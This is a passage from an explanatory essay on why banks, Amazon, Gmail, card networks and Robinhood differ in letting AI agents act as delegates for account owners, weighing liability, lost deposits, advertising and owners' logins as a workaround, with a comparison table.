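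A service can avoid vetting software as if it were a person. Robinhood ties each AI agent to a customer it already knows, who legally owns the account. Visa requires companies that offer shopping agents to register. A company that writes its own terms therefore has a weaker excuse when those terms assume a human delegate. Such rules are a real obstacle for powers of attorney and government forms, because a legislature or an agency would have to change them.

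### Advertising and cheap deposits

AI agents could cost some services money even if they never made a mistake. Perplexity made this argument about Amazon's advertising. Amazon gave other reasons for objecting to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, so the commercial motive is a competitor's inference.

The evidence is more direct for banks. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that AI agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-paying products. Meta's launch of its AI assistant Muse in September 2026 added to this concern. In *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?*, Pizzolato (2026) reports fears that AI agents will take over retail banking tasks and suggests that banks may not be doing enough to prevent this.

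The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, so a customer with $10,000 in one earns about $10 a year. An AI agent that moved the money to an account paying 4% would raise that to $400.

Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. The estimate assumes the banks would have to pay interest on all of these deposits, so it probably overstates the effect that AI agents would have at first.

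Fear of losing deposits doesn't fully explain why banks restrict AI agents. The big banks don't seem to offer even limited access, such as permission to pay $250 a month to a family's existing suppliers. An agent with that permission couldn't move anyone's savings or lose much to a thief. Uncertainty about liability better explains why banks don't offer it.

A service may also prefer to provide the AI agent itself. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes text in the Gmail app suggesting that Google is working on letting Gemini carry out tasks from the inbox. Gemini would wait for the owner's confirmation before sending an email. Google could do this without making Gemini a delegate. But Google also lets outside apps access Gmail once they pass its verification, so its work on Gemini doesn't show that Google wants to exclude competitors.

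### The owner's login as a substitute

Many people can already use an AI agent without the service's help by letting it work in their logged-in account. For example, Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* explains that subscribers to its AI Ultra plan can have Gemini Agent do tasks in a live web browser. Disconnecting Gmail from Gemini doesn't reliably keep the agent out of the mailbox, because it may still use Gmail in the browser if the subscriber asks it to.

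While agents can use the owner's login, owners have little reason to demand a delegate feature, and agent developers have little reason to wait for one. No company has cited this lack of demand as its reason for not building the feature, but the explanation fits what happened at hospitals, where many caregivers considered the patient's login good enough.

The workaround becomes less attractive when services block it. Several bank and industry executives told Mills that customers will want to use AI agents and that banks will need a middle ground, but that being permissive now is too risky. Robinhood advertised its feature as a replacement for "workarounds or unofficial APIs", meaning unapproved ways for software to access an account. It evidently saw customers' use of workarounds as a sign of demand.

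### What employers and card networks have

Google offers different agents to employers and consumers. In October, it introduced a Gemini agent for work that has its own Gmail account (Hale, 2026, *Google reveals Gemini Agents*). *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reports that only enterprise customers in a private preview could use it, and that Google hadn't announced a wider consumer release. A separate product, Gemini Agent, can use the owner's Gmail in a browser and requires a personal account.

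A likely explanation for this difference is that an employer has many accounts to supervise. Its administrator needs to know whether an employee or an AI agent deleted a file, and can insist on a product that records which of them did it. A person with one account has less need for that record and less power to demand it. Willingness to pay doesn't explain the difference, because consumers pay for Gemini Agent too.

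Card networks have accommodated AI agents without such an administrator. The table compares them with other services. Its middle column is partly an inference from how the companies earn money.

| Service | Has an administrator | Gains when AI agents are active | Way to settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 at work | Yes | Yes, from licenses | Contract with the employer |
| Card networks | No | Yes, from more card purchases | Network rules |
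| Robinhood | No | Probably, from trading and card use | Review by support staff |
| Large banks | No | Unclear, and they could lose deposits | Federal rules on disputed transfers |
| Amazon | No | Gains sales but may lose advertising | Returns and refunds |
| Personal Gmail | No | Little | None for a delegate's mistakes |

The first three services can all expect to earn more when AI agents do more, and they have found ways to contain the losses, through contracts in the first two cases and a separate pot of money in Robinhood's. Card networks and Robinhood manage this without an administrator. A dispute process isn't enough by itself to make a service open to agents, since large banks have one and still keep AI agents from moving money.

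Six examples can't prove that profit decides whether services offer delegate access to AI agents, especially since the banks' safety concerns and their interest in keeping deposits lead to the same policy. Bank of America and JPMorgan have both tied their restrictions to unfinished work on liability rules and protective tools. If they finish that work and then let only their own AI agents make payments, safety will be a much less convincing explanation for the restrictions.
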